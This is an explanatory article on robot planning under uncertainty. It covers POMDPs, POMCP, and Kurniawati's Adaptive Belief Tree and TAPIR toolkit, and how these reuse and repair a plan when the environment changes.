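# Hanna Kurniawati's planners for changing environments: the Adaptive Belief Tree and TAPIR

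## Planning under uncertainty, and what a changed model does to a plan

The Adaptive Belief Tree (ABT) is a planning algorithm for robots that have only uncertain information about their own state and whose surroundings change while they work. In one test task its developers used, a robot searches a home for an elderly woman who walks from room to room. During the search, new furniture and appliances arrive, so she starts to linger in places she used to pass. Because the robot's plan was based on her old habits, part of it is now wrong, but much of it may still be good. ABT is designed to keep the good part.

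Hanna Kurniawati is a professor of computing at the Australian National University and has a doctorate in robot motion planning from the National University of Singapore. She developed ABT earlier in her career, at the University of Queensland, with Vinay Yadav, an intern from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur. They published their paper on it in 2013.

*An Online POMDP Solver for Uncertainty Planning in Dynamic Environment*, by Kurniawati and Yadav, describes the home as a grid of cells. The robot can stay still or move one cell in any of eight directions, but one move in five takes it to the left or right of the intended cell. Ceiling sensors report which quarter of the home the woman is in and are right nine times in ten. The robot can locate her exactly only from one cell away. "There's no such thing as perfect sensors," Kurniawati remarks in ANU School of Computing's *From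 Melbourne to Dublin* (2026). A planner that treated every ceiling reading as correct would send this robot to the wrong quarter of the home one time in ten.

### States, beliefs and values

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kurniawati and Yadav write it as a list of eight elements, ⟨S, A, O, T, Z, R, b₀, γ⟩, and Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, a recent paper from Kurniawati's group, still use the same eight:

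- S is the set of states. A state fixes everything that matters to the decision, such as where the robot and the woman are. The search task has 923,520 of them.
- A is the set of actions, nine in this task.
- O is the set of observations the robot may receive, here 100,000.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once action a has led to s′.
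- R(s, a) is the reward, a number that is high for reaching the goal and slightly negative for an ordinary move.
- b₀ is the initial belief, a probability distribution over the states in which the robot may start.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, which keeps the total finite however long the task runs.

The true state stays hidden, so the robot carries a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

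b′(s′) = η Z(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor Z then gives more weight to the states that would explain the observation and less to the rest, and η rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the woman is equally likely to be in any quarter of the home and the ceiling sensors report the north-east. The probability that she is there rises from 25 to 90 per cent. If she stays put and the sensors give the same report again, it rises above 99 per cent.

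A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each belief. Its value at b is the total discounted reward the robot can expect by following it from there:

V(b, π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Planners mostly work with a related quantity, the Q-value, which is the expected reward of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V∗(b′)

Here R(b, a) is the immediate reward averaged over the belief, P(o | b, a) is the probability of each observation, and V∗(b′) is the best value attainable from the resulting belief. The optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. An action that brings no immediate reward, such as a detour for a better view, can still have the highest Q-value because of the beliefs it leads to, so nobody has to program information-gathering separately.

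Computing these values exactly is infeasible for most robots. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) note in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite and undecidable when it is not. One obstacle is the size of the belief tree, whose nodes are beliefs and whose edges are pairs of an action and an observation. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) point out in *DESPOT* that a full tree of depth D has on the order of (|A| × |O|) to the power D nodes. With nine actions and 100,000 observations, looking two steps ahead produces about 810 billion beliefs. A single exact belief update can also take time that grows with the square of the number of states.

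Sampling avoids both obstacles. A particle is one sampled state, and a set of particles represents a belief. If 300 of 1,000 particles place the woman in the kitchen, the belief gives the kitchen 30 per cent. The planner also needs only a generative model instead of a table of T and Z. This model is a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a sampled next state, an observation and a reward. Engineers can often write such a simulator for a complicated robot even when they cannot write down the probabilities.

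### Tree search by simulation

In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), Silver and Veness combined particles and a generative model in an algorithm called Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP). It is an online solver, so it plans while the robot is acting, and it builds only the parts of the belief tree that look promising.

Each simulation starts from a state drawn at random from the particles of the current belief. The algorithm picks an action, passes the state and action to the simulator, and follows the branch for the observation the simulator returns. It repeats this down the tree until it reaches a history of actions and observations that is not yet in the tree. It adds one node for that history and estimates the remaining reward with a rollout, a quick continuation of the simulation under a simple rule such as choosing actions at random. Then it goes back up the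 path and updates the Q-value estimate for each action taken. This estimate is the average discounted return of all simulations that took that action at that node.

Within the tree, POMCP chooses actions by a rule called UCB1, which comes from the study of gambling machines with unknown payouts. At belief b it takes the action a that maximises

Q̂(b, a) + c √( log N(b) / N(b, a) )

Q̂(b, a) is the average return so far, N(b) the number of simulations that have passed through b, and N(b, a) the number of those that chose a. The first term favours actions with high average returns. The second is a bonus for actions with few trials, which shrinks each time the search tries a and grows slowly while it tries other actions. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus, and with c = 0 the search follows the best average. If one action has averaged 10 over 90 trials and another has averaged 8 over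 10 trials, then with c = 1 their scores are about 10.2 and 8.7, and the search picks the first. With c = 5 the scores are about 11.1 and 11.4, and the search picks the second. The rule applies only after every action at the node has been tried at least once.

When the planning time runs out, the robot carries out the action with the highest average and receives a real observation. To update the belief, POMCP draws an old particle, runs it through the simulator with the action just taken, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, and the algorithm discards the rest of the tree.

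Early simulations try poor actions, and their returns pull the averages down. Silver and Veness prove that, with a suitable c and a correct belief, the estimates still converge to the optimal values, with an error that falls in proportion to log N / N. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and Ye and colleagues warn that UCB1 can be too greedy before then, with an extremely poor worst-case running time. Silver and Veness ran the method on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes POMCP as widely adopted, and Liang and colleagues compare their own planner against it. Liang and colleagues also observe that online solvers of this family, including ABT, try every action at every sampled belief and tend to do badly when a task requires looking more than about 15 steps ahead.

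### When the model changes

All of this assumes that the simulator describes the world correctly. A new armchair changes T because the woman now stops beside it, but the stored averages came from simulations in which she kept walking.

One response is to plan for every possible change in advance by making each uncertain feature of the world part of the state. The result is a single POMDP whose optimal policy is right whatever happens, but it has many more states. Ten pieces of furniture that may or may not appear would multiply the 923,520 states of the search task by 1,024, to nearly a billion. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains that the enlarged state space becomes countably infinite when the whole model is unknown.

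Recent work has made a related kind of hedging more practical. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) look for the policy that performs best in the worst case across a set of models, and their method can handle more than 100,000 models. In a small example, an obstacle may be in any of three places. Policies optimised for one placement hit the obstacle at least once on average in some other placement, while the robust policy had at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting it in any. But someone has to list the models beforehand, and the method assumes that the true model stays fixed during the run, which is false if furniture arrives halfway through.

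Replanning, which means discarding the policy and computing a new one from scratch, needs no such foresight. How long it takes depends on the solver. Offline solvers compute the whole policy before the robot moves, and Ross and colleagues write that a small change in the dynamics can mean hours or days of recomputation for them. Online solvers plan again at each step, so some of them can use a new model without extra computation, which Ross and colleagues consider an advantage. But the robot has only moments to plan, and a solver that starts from scratch spends them recomputing what it had already worked out about the unchanged rooms.

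The published POMCP algorithm keeps the subtree below the real observation, but the software its author released recomputes everything at each step, according to Kurniawati and Yadav. Even if the subtree is kept, its averages are out of date after a model change because they were computed under the old model. Novitsky, Barenboim and Indelman (2024), in *Previous Knowledge Utilization In Online Anytime Belief Space Planning*, report that most tree-search methods for continuous spaces still discard the results of earlier planning sessions. They cut computation time by reweighting old simulated trajectories to fit the current belief, but the model stays the same.

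Repair corrects only the parts of a plan that the change has made wrong. It saves the most computation when changes are local, as they usually are in a house or a harbour. The planner has to store its earlier work in a searchable form, and it needs information about which states the change affects. Repair may also keep a part of the plan that is still correct but no longer the best available.

### Point-Based Policy Transformation

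Kurniawati had tried policy repair once before ABT, with Nicholas Patrikalakis, an ocean engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their 2012 algorithm, described in *Point-Based Policy Transformation*, starts from a description of the new model and a policy that an offline solver has computed. It first marks the affected states, those in which some transition probability, observation probability or reward differs between the two models. It then samples the beliefs that the robot can reach under the old policy, arranges them in a belief tree, and sorts them into three classes.

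A belief is directly affected if it assigns any probability to an affected state. It is indirectly affected if it assigns no probability to affected states but the old policy can lead from it to a directly affected belief. All other beliefs are unaffected, and the old policy has the same value at them as before. For example, if a whirlpool has formed in a channel that an underwater vehicle is approaching, beliefs that the vehicle may be in the whirlpool are directly affected. Beliefs that place it on the approach are indirectly affected, and these matter most for the repair because the vehicle can still steer another way.

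So the algorithm restarts its search from the indirectly affected beliefs, most often from those where earlier searches raised the value of the starting belief. Each search runs forward until it comes close to an unaffected belief, where the old policy can take over, and the new values then pass back up the tree to the root. Sampling can wrongly class an affected belief as unaffected if none of the simulated runs from it touches the changed region. Kurniawati and Patrikalakis bound this error. If at least one run in ten from any affected belief would touch the region, then by their formula 57 runs per belief are enough to keep the misclassified share below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

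The algorithm converges, with high probability, to a good approximation of the best policy among those that leave the unaffected beliefs alone. It can therefore miss a better policy that changes what the vehicle does at those beliefs. Suppose a shortcut opens well away from the old route. Under the old policy, no belief on the route leads into the changed region, so they all count as unaffected, and the repair would not send the vehicle through the shortcut.

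The two tests simulated an autonomous underwater vehicle among offshore platforms, in a flat area 250 metres square. Each move could miss its target by up to 2.5 metres, and the vehicle could fix its position only within range of a transponder. The reward for reaching the goal was 100,000, with penalties of 25,000 for entering the centre of a vortex and 1 for each move. In one test, new vortices appeared, changing the rewards. In the other, an existing vortex grew stronger and dragged the vehicle halfway to its centre, changing the transitions.

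Kurniawati and Patrikalakis prepared 30 policies for each original problem, spending two hours of computation on each, and repaired every policy ten times. They also ran SARSOP, which Kurniawati had co-developed and which was then the fastest offline solver, on the changed problem, once from scratch and once starting from the old policy. Every ten minutes they scored the policies over 500 simulated runs. Repair produced good policies within minutes, and SARSOP had not matched them after two hours, even when it started from the old policy. The comparison with that second SARSOP run is more informative, because both methods had the old policy and only the repair algorithm used the difference between the two models. The evidence is still narrow because it comes from two variants of one navigation problem, both with a change confined to a small region.

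The method also had three limits that made it unsuitable for a robot in motion. Someone had to know the changes before execution began. The new model's states, actions and observations had to correspond one to one with the old model's, so a change could alter probabilities and rewards but could not add or remove a state. The method also took minutes, which is too long for a vehicle already in the current. ABT, a year later, removed all three limits. It repairs its policy in milliseconds during the run and accepts changes to the state, action and observation spaces.

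## How the Adaptive Belief Tree keeps and repairs its policy

ABT keeps the simulations it runs, because repairing a plan requires tracing each number in it back to the simulations that produced it. POMCP cannot do this, since each node in its tree holds only averages, counts and particles.

### What ABT stores

The basic record is the episode, one simulated run. Kurniawati and Yadav write it as a sequence of quadruples (s, a, o, r), each holding a state, the action taken there, the observation that followed and the reward. The last element has only a state and a reward. If the episode stops before the task ends, that last reward includes an estimate of future rewards.

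Each episode follows one path through the belief tree, because its actions and observations determine the branch at every level. Many episodes can share a path. The root is the initial belief b₀, and the particles of a belief at depth l are the states at position l in the episodes that pass through it. If 40 episodes begin with the same action and observation, the 40 states they reach after that action are particles of the same belief, one level below the root.

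ABT also indexes every sampled state in a range tree, a data structure that can quickly find all the points inside a box. Each state's label lists the episodes that contain the state and its position in each. ABT can therefore find the episodes that visited a given place on the map, and then the beliefs whose values depend on those episodes.

As in POMCP, the Q-value estimate is a mean discounted return, here taken over the stored episodes that pass through belief b and take action a there:

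Q̂(b, a) = (1 / |H(b, a)|) Σₕ V(h, l), where V(h, l) = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ˡ rᵢ for i ≥ l

H(b, a) is the set of those episodes, l is the depth of b in the tree, and V(h, l) is the return of episode h from position l onwards. The policy at b is the action with the highest estimate. Early episodes that continue badly lower the average, and ABT relies on UCB1 to produce enough better episodes to outweigh them.

### Planning before and during the run

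Before the robot moves, ABT samples episodes from b₀ using its current model and builds the index. At each step, ABT first repairs the stored episodes if the model has changed since the last step, then uses the remaining time to add new episodes from the current belief. The robot carries out the best action and receives an observation, and ABT updates the belief.

To add an episode, ABT draws a particle from the current belief. The particle is a state in an earlier episode, and the new episode copies that episode up to that state, so every stored episode starts at the root. From there, ABT chooses actions with UCB1 as long as every action has been tried at each node it reaches. At the first node with untried actions, it picks one of them at random, simulates one step and estimates the remaining reward with a rollout.

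ABT has two ways of making this estimate. One is to treat the problem as deterministic, assuming that the robot knows its state and that every move succeeds. An ordinary motion planner then finds a good route from the sampled state, and the total reward along that route is the estimate. This estimate tends to be optimistic, and it leaves out the value of gathering information because the method assumes the robot already knows its state.

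The other estimate uses the policy ABT already has. ABT samples an observation, computes the belief that would result, and looks for the nearest belief in the tree. If that belief is close enough, ABT simulates the robot following the stored policy from there until it reaches a leaf, and takes the discounted reward as the estimate. Otherwise, it uses the motion planner instead. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, gives this use of nearby beliefs as one reason ABT finds good strategies much faster than POMCP when similar beliefs call for similar actions.

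The distance between two beliefs is the expected distance between a state drawn from one and a state drawn independently from the other. By this measure, a spread-out belief has a distance greater than zero even from itself. If a robot is equally likely to be at either of two points ten metres apart, its belief is five metres from an identical copy. With a strict threshold, ABT would therefore fall back on the deterministic estimate when the robot is most uncertain.

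A rule called Exp3 chooses between the two estimates. Like UCB1, it is a gambling-machine rule, but it makes no statistical assumptions about how the payouts behave. Kurniawati and Yadav needed such a rule because ABT makes this choice for the tree as a whole instead of separately at each belief, and UCB1 assumes payouts whose distribution stays the same. Each kind of rollout i has a weight wᵢ and a probability pᵢ. After ABT has used rollout i, it updates them as follows:

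wᵢ ← wᵢ exp( cᵣ max(0, ΔV) / 2pᵢ )

pᵢ ← (1 − cᵣ) wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂) + cᵣ / 2

ΔV is the change in the estimated value of the belief from which the episode started, so a rollout gains weight only when that value rises. Dividing by pᵢ makes the gain larger for a rollout that ABT seldom uses. If both rollouts start with equal weights, cᵣ is 0.2 and a deterministic rollout raises the value by 5, its probability goes from 50 to 68 per cent. Neither probability can fall below cᵣ/2, here 10 per cent, so ABT always has some chance of using either rollout.

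### Repairing the tree after a change

When the model changes, ABT goes through these steps:

1. It receives the set of affected states, either from a comparison of the old and new maps or from the user.
2. It draws a box around each connected group of affected states and asks the range tree for every sampled state inside. It drops any that fall in the box without being affected.
3. It reads the labels on the remaining states to find the affected episodes.
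4. In each of these episodes it finds the first affected state and steps back one element. If this takes it to the start, it deletes the episode, because simulating the whole of it again would be no better than sampling a new one.
5. Otherwise it runs the episode's old actions again from that element, using the new simulator, and records the new states, observations and rewards.
6. It detaches the episode from its old path in the tree and attaches it to the path that fits the new observations.
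7. It updates the averages at every belief that has gained or lost an episode.

ABT steps back to the action before an affected state because that action brought the robot there. If an armchair now stands in a cell, the move into that cell is no longer possible. The 2013 algorithm also has the motion planner replace old actions that are plainly bad under the new model, such as driving into the armchair. Klimenko, Song and Kurniawati explain in *TAPIR*, their 2014 paper on the open-source toolkit that implements ABT, that the toolkit's standard repair replays the same actions instead.

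In a made-up example, a robot can go left or right, and ABT has stored five episodes for each choice. The left-hand episodes return 80 each and the right-hand ones return 60 each, so the robot plans to go left. Then an obstacle appears on the left. One left-hand episode meets it almost at once, and ABT deletes that episode. Three meet it later, and ABT re-simulates them with a return of 30 each. The fifth never comes near it and keeps its 80. The estimate for going left is now (80 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 42.5. The estimate for going right is still 60, and ABT doesn't recompute any of those episodes, so the robot goes right.

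Kurniawati and Yadav put the time for finding the affected episodes at

O( (log |S′|)ᵈ + k + |H′| )

where S′ is the set of sampled states, d the number of dimensions of the state space, k the number of states that the box queries return and H′ the set of affected episodes. With a million sampled states, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20. The first term is then about 400 in two dimensions and 160,000 in four. In five dimensions it is 3.2 million, so the bound is no better than checking every state in turn.

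The shape of the change also affects k. A thin wall running diagonally across a 50 × 50 grid fills about 50 cells, but its bounding box covers all 2,500. An armchair that makes the elderly woman linger affects every state in which she is beside it, wherever the robot is. ABT still has to re-simulate every episode it finds.

Repair can also miss errors at the ends of episodes. ABT stores only the total of each rollout estimate, not the states along the way. If a new obstacle blocks the route the motion planner assumed but affects none of the episode's stored states, the range query returns nothing for that episode, and the outdated estimate stays in the average.

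Stepping back one element also biases the repaired sample. Suppose 100 episodes pass a place where the current has a 20 per cent chance of pushing an underwater vehicle sideways, and 20 of them drift into cells where a vortex has now formed. If only the vortex cells count as affected, ABT repeats the last move for those 20 episodes alone, and about 16 of them miss the vortex. Only about 4 of the 100 episodes then enter it, so ABT estimates the risk at about 4 per cent instead of 20 until new episodes correct the figure.

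Novitsky and colleagues address a related mismatch with multiple importance sampling, which weights each old sample by how likely it is under the distribution of interest relative to how likely it was under the distributions that produced it. ABT gives every episode the same weight, which is simpler and suits a planner that has only a simulator, because importance weights normally require explicit probabilities.

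### Does the policy converge?

Kurniawati and Yadav state that ABT converges in probability to the optimal policy for the current belief under the current model. If the model stays the same, they rely on the convergence theorem for POMCP, which uses the same rule for choosing actions. If it changes, they argue that the repaired policy is just another starting point, since the new episodes ABT adds eventually outweigh the repaired ones.

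For example, if 1,000 repaired episodes give returns that are 20 too low on average, then 1,000 accurate new ones reduce the error to 10, and 19,000 reduce it to 1. But the argument applies only in the limit and doesn't bound how bad the policy may be after the few hundred or few thousand episodes that fit into one step. If the model changes again before the new episodes outweigh the old, the count starts over, and a robot in a home where people keep moving the furniture may never get near the limit.

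The left-right example shows how long a repaired estimate can keep the search on the worse action. Suppose the one untouched left-hand episode followed a route round the obstacle that is worth 80 whenever the robot takes it. Going left is then still better, and the switch to the right is a mistake. Four more episodes along that route would raise the left-hand average to 61.25, enough to reverse the switch. But UCB1 has to choose left before it can sample the route again, and if going right keeps returning 60, how long that takes depends on the exploration constant c. The search goes right seven more times before it tries left again with c = 50, and more than 230,000 times with c = 10. For comparison, ABT added at most 2,500 particles per step in its 2013 tests.

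The POMCP theorem has also lost part of its support since 2013. Silver and Veness proved it by treating each history of actions and observations as a state in a fully observable problem, which let them apply a 2006 proof about UCT, the algorithm that uses UCB1 at every node of a search tree. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) showed that the 2006 proof is incorrect as stated. It assumes a kind of independence that does not hold, because the returns at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search goes on.

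Shah and colleagues obtained a valid proof by changing the exploration bonus. They replaced UCB1's √(log N(b) / N(b, a)) with N(b)^(1/4) / √N(b, a), which grows much faster for an action the search rarely tries. With this bonus and c = 10, the search in the example would return to the left after about 250 more right-hand episodes instead of 230,000. Later work, such as *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025), deals with actions that have random outcomes, as a robot's actions do.

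POMCP and ABT may still converge. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) proves that a variant of POMCP converges in the limit, though it gives no rate. The log N / N rate that Kurniawati and Yadav quote for ABT rested on the faulty proof, so it is no longer established.

Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, prove a replacement bound for a version of POMCP modified to use the new exploration bonus. With their default settings, the bound on the error in the starting belief's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. They assume a fixed planning horizon and a minimum probability for every observation that can occur, and leave the infinite-horizon case open. The bound does not cover ABT, which uses the old bonus and starts each search from a tree that may contain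 many repaired episodes.

Searches can still be very slow with the new bonus. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analyse a chain of steps. At each step, the search can stop for a reward slightly lower than at the step before, or continue towards a reward of 1 at the end. By their formula for a bonus of the same form as Shah and colleagues', a 40-step chain takes at least 2^65,536 simulations to solve, although the full tree has only about a trillion paths. The bound for the original logarithmic bonus grows even faster with the length of the chain.

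This is a worst case built to defeat the search, and ABT has some protection against it because a deterministic motion planner would find the reward at the end of the chain and return it in the first rollout. The protection is weaker when the good path depends on gathering information, which the deterministic estimate leaves out.

### Changes that open new options

When a new obstacle appears, the range tree can find the stored episodes that passed through the space it now fills. If someone removes a wall, however, a query for the space it filled returns nothing, because no stored episode contains a state there. The states next to the wall may count as affected, because a move towards it now succeeds. But ABT mostly replays old actions, so a replayed episode would pass through the gap only if the robot had already tried to drive into the wall. The search is unlikely to keep sampling such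 moves, since they used to fail.

ABT therefore has to sample again to find a shortcut. It still improves on Point-Based Policy Transformation, which can miss a shortcut permanently, because ABT keeps exploring everywhere the robot can reach from its current belief. The motion planner also uses the new map, so once the search adds a node near the gap, the rollout can find the shorter route.

However, the stored episodes can slow this down. Suppose 1,000 old episodes through a doorway have an average return of 40, the alternative is worth 60, and a new shortcut behind the doorway makes going through it worth 90. ABT needs 667 new episodes with a return of 90 before the doorway's average passes 60. A planner that started from scratch would have no old returns to outweigh and might need only a handful of episodes. Klimenko and colleagues give TAPIR the option of replanning from scratch when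 the model changes so much that little of the old policy is worth keeping.

ABT incorporates a new action more easily than a new route. When the robot gains an action, that action is untried at each node the search visits, so ABT tries it there before going back to UCB1.

### What ABT has to be told

ABT does not detect changes itself, so it must be given a list of the affected states. This is easy for a new obstacle, since a robot with a laser scanner can update its map. A change in someone's habits is harder to handle. If the robot sees the woman pause by an armchair, some other program has to infer whether she now does so regularly before ABT can act on it. If the list is incomplete, the episodes that pass only through the missing states keep their old returns, and the algorithm does not flag them as wrong.

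The 2013 paper also overstates what the method can do. Kurniawati and Yadav write that it can handle "any types of changes in the model", reasoning that any change, including a new action or a new kind of observation, appears as different behaviour in some set of states. A year later, Klimenko and colleagues excluded changes in the number of state variables. ABT can add or remove states, as when an obstacle takes cells out of the map, but each state must keep the same list of variables. If a second person moves into the home, every state must also include her position, which no stored episode contains. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) describes a planner that reuses its tree when newly seen objects add variables.

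## The TAPIR toolkit and the simulation results

TAPIR (Toolkit for approximating and Adapting POMDP solutions In Real time) is the software version of ABT. Klimenko and colleagues released it as C++ source code under the GNU General Public License. They wanted to remove two obstacles to using POMDPs in robotics. Most solvers required a model that never changed, and most of the software was hard to use. When the model changes, TAPIR gets the list of affected states from a function that the user writes.

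### What the user writes

A TAPIR user describes the robot's task in a class called `Model`. Its main functions are:

- `sampleAnInitState`, which returns a state drawn from the initial belief.
- `generateStep`, the generative model, which takes the place of T, Z and R.
- `getHeuristicFunction`, which supplies the estimate of future reward where an episode stops early.
- `applyChanges`, which tells the solver which states a change in the model affects.

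The user also has to list the actions the search can try, but not the states or observations, because TAPIR only deals with those the simulator produces. This also lets it handle continuous states. For the robot that looks after the elderly woman, `generateStep` would simulate the movements of the robot and the woman and sample a reading from the ceiling sensors.

The choice of heuristic has a large effect on performance. TAPIR offers an ordinary rollout that works for any problem, but its two worked examples instead use a heuristic that solves a simplified version of the task, in which the robot can see the true state. The resulting estimate is less optimistic than the deterministic one in the 2013 algorithm, because moves can still fail, but it also leaves out the value of gathering information.

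Users may also need to write their own particle filter. If few stored episodes match the robot's latest observation, the current belief has too few particles. By default, TAPIR makes new ones by rejection sampling, as POMCP does. Klimenko and colleagues supply much faster, problem-specific methods for both examples.

### Inside the toolkit

A researcher can replace each of the solver's modules separately. The `changes` module repairs episodes, and the `search` module chooses actions with UCB1 and calls the heuristic at new nodes. The `indexing` module finds the sampled states in a given region. It uses an R*-tree, which groups nearby points into nested boxes, instead of the range tree of the 2013 paper. R*-trees are usually fast, but Kurniawati and Yadav's search-time bound for range trees does not apply to them.

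A `serialization` module saves the solver's state to a file. The `solve` program plans in advance and writes the policy to disk. The `simulate` program then loads the policy and keeps improving it during the run. A robot can therefore start with a policy that took far longer to compute than one planning step allows.

Published accounts differ on how the software calculates its Q-values. Klimenko and colleagues write that TAPIR by default averages the returns of all episodes through a belief, as in the 2013 algorithm. But Hoerger, Kurniawati and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Discretization using Voronoi Trees for Continuous POMDPs*, state that the ABT software uses a stochastic Bellman backup, citing the TAPIR paper. With this rule, an episode contributes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action known at the next belief, regardless of the rewards it later received.

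The two rules can give very different values. Suppose 90 of the 100 episodes through a belief tried an action that returned 0, and the other 10 tried one that returned 90. Averaging sends a value of 9 up the tree, while a Bellman backup sends 90. The Bellman rule helps when good rewards are rare and deep in the tree, but it can also send up an estimate that is high only by luck.

TAPIR can run as a node in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs for sensing, planning and movement exchange messages. It also connects to V-REP, a robot simulator, where a user can click on a cell to add or remove an obstacle while the planner runs. In a demonstration video, a simulated robot watches over a worker in a building it has no map of. The robot builds a map with a laser scanner, and each map update changes the model, so TAPIR adapts the policy.

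### Continuous actions and a successor

UCB1 cannot try every action if the robot can move in any direction by any distance. Seiler, Kurniawati and Singh addressed this in *An Online and Approximate Solver for POMDPs with Continuous Action Space* (2015) with GPS-ABT, an extension that is now part of TAPIR. It gives UCB1 a small set of candidate actions and moves the set towards better ones. With two-dimensional actions, the candidates are a central action and four others around it at a fixed distance. If one of the four has the highest estimated value, it becomes the new centre; otherwise, the distance halves. The method converges to the best action if the Q-value has a single peak, and otherwise to a local peak.

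Seiler and colleagues tested GPS-ABT on a task like air hockey, in which a robot must knock a disc into a goal without hitting forbidden areas. When planning three steps ahead, ordinary ABT scored −79.3, −5.0 and −73.6 with 9, 36 and 81 fixed actions, while GPS-ABT scored 238.2 and 223.0 with two different settings. The coarse set of actions lacked the shots the robot needed, and the fine one made the tree too wide to search in one second. On a chase task, the best version of GPS-ABT scored only slightly higher than the best fixed set, −8.2 against −9.3. The model stayed the same in both tasks, so neither tested how well the planner repairs its policy when the model changes.

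The On-line POMDP Planning Toolkit (OPPT) has since replaced TAPIR, with ABT as its default solver (Hoerger, Kurniawati and Elfes, *A Software Framework for Planning under Partial Observability*, 2018). For a standard task, such as moving an arm to a goal despite noise, users write a configuration file and supply 3D models of the robot and its surroundings, with no programming. They can also replace part of the model during a run, for instance when a sensor deteriorates. OPPT keeps separate models for planning and for the simulated world, so a researcher could change the simulated world without passing the changes to the planner and measure how much an incomplete list of changes reduces performance.

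Hoerger, Kurniawati and Elfes also measured where the computing time goes. For a simulated seven-joint arm in an office, about 67 per cent went on physics and collision checks and 28 per cent on the heuristic, which left about 5 per cent for the belief tree. On such a robot, each episode that ABT can keep saves a time-consuming simulation.

Kurniawati's Robust Decision-making & Learning Lab lists OPPT among its active projects and describes TAPIR as "An early version of OPPT". TAPIR's source code is still public, but its repository page, the TAPIR Development Team's *Toolkit for approximating and Adapting POMDP solutions In Realtime (TAPIR)*, offers no packaged releases. The newest systems listed there as tested are Ubuntu 16.04 and ROS Kinetic, whose standard support ended in 2021. RDLLab's *On-line POMDP Planning Toolkit (OPPT)* is somewhat newer, with an installation script tested on Ubuntu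 versions up to 20.04.

### The 2013 tests

Kurniawati and Yadav tested ABT in simulation on three tasks. They set the changes to occur at fixed time steps so that fast and slow planners would face the same changes.

In the underwater navigation problem, a vehicle crosses a grid of 51 by 52 cells towards a goal, and one move in five goes off course. The planner's initial model includes only the start and goal regions and the beacons the vehicle uses to locate itself. At step 10, obstacles are added to the model. They hide some beacons but also serve as landmarks, which reduces the number of states from 2,652 to 2,274 and raises the number of observations from 104 to 142. A vortex is added at step 20.

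The other two tasks take place in the home with the elderly woman. In homecare, which has about 1.9 million states, the robot must reach her when she calls for help. New furniture changes her habits at steps 30, 60, 90 and 120. In target finding, the search task described earlier, her habits change at steps 30 and 60.

Kurniawati and Yadav tuned ABT and POMCP for each task. They generated 30 initial policies with ABT and ran each 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs per task, compared with 500 for POMCP. POMCP used 1,024 particles per step, and ABT added 1,000 or 2,500. The rewards below are given with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

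| Task | Planner | Total discounted reward | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | POMCP | 138.98 ± 47.77 | 754.00 ms |
| | ABT, 1,000 particles | 185.50 ± 38.23 | 42.90 ms |
| Homecare | POMCP | 2,251.04 ± 275.98 | 1,933.75 ms |
| | ABT, 1,000 particles | 2,297.34 ± 102.91 | 16.12 ms |
| | ABT, 2,500 particles | 2,509.38 ± 104.53 | 39.98 ms |
| Target finding | POMCP | 2,237.12 ± 142.32 | 1,221.95 ms |
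| | ABT, 1,000 particles | 2,284.69 ± 60.28 | 15.12 ms |
| | ABT, 2,500 particles | 2,594.35 ± 60.28 | 44.61 ms |

Kurniawati and Yadav conclude that ABT significantly outperforms POMCP in all three tasks. That is true of speed, but the evidence on reward is weaker. With 1,000 particles, ABT's average reward is higher in every task, but the intervals overlap each time, as they do in homecare with 2,500 particles. The clear gain is in target finding with 2,500 particles, where ABT leads by about 357, with a margin of error of about 155 on the difference.

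The largest speed-up is in homecare, where POMCP took 1,933.75 ms and ABT took 16.12 ms, a factor of about 120. Kurniawati and Yadav credit the results to reuse, which lets ABT concentrate on the promising parts of the tree. But the two planners processed almost the same number of particles per step. If each particle stands for one simulation, POMCP spent about 1.9 ms on each and ABT about 0.016 ms. Keeping old episodes does not by itself make a new one 120 times faster to simulate, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the rollouts, the belief updates and the code.

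Repair time varied widely between tasks. One repair took about 87 ms in underwater navigation, twice as long as the average step, because the motion planner was slow in that more complicated environment. In the two home tasks, a repair took less than 1.5 ms on average, too short for the computer's timer to measure accurately.

ABT needed 364 ms to compute its initial policy for the underwater task and about 63 ms for each of the home tasks. Repair was several times faster than building a first policy. The initial times are only a rough guide to how long a restart would take, since a restart would begin from a different belief and wouldn't need a policy of the same size.

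### The 2014 tests

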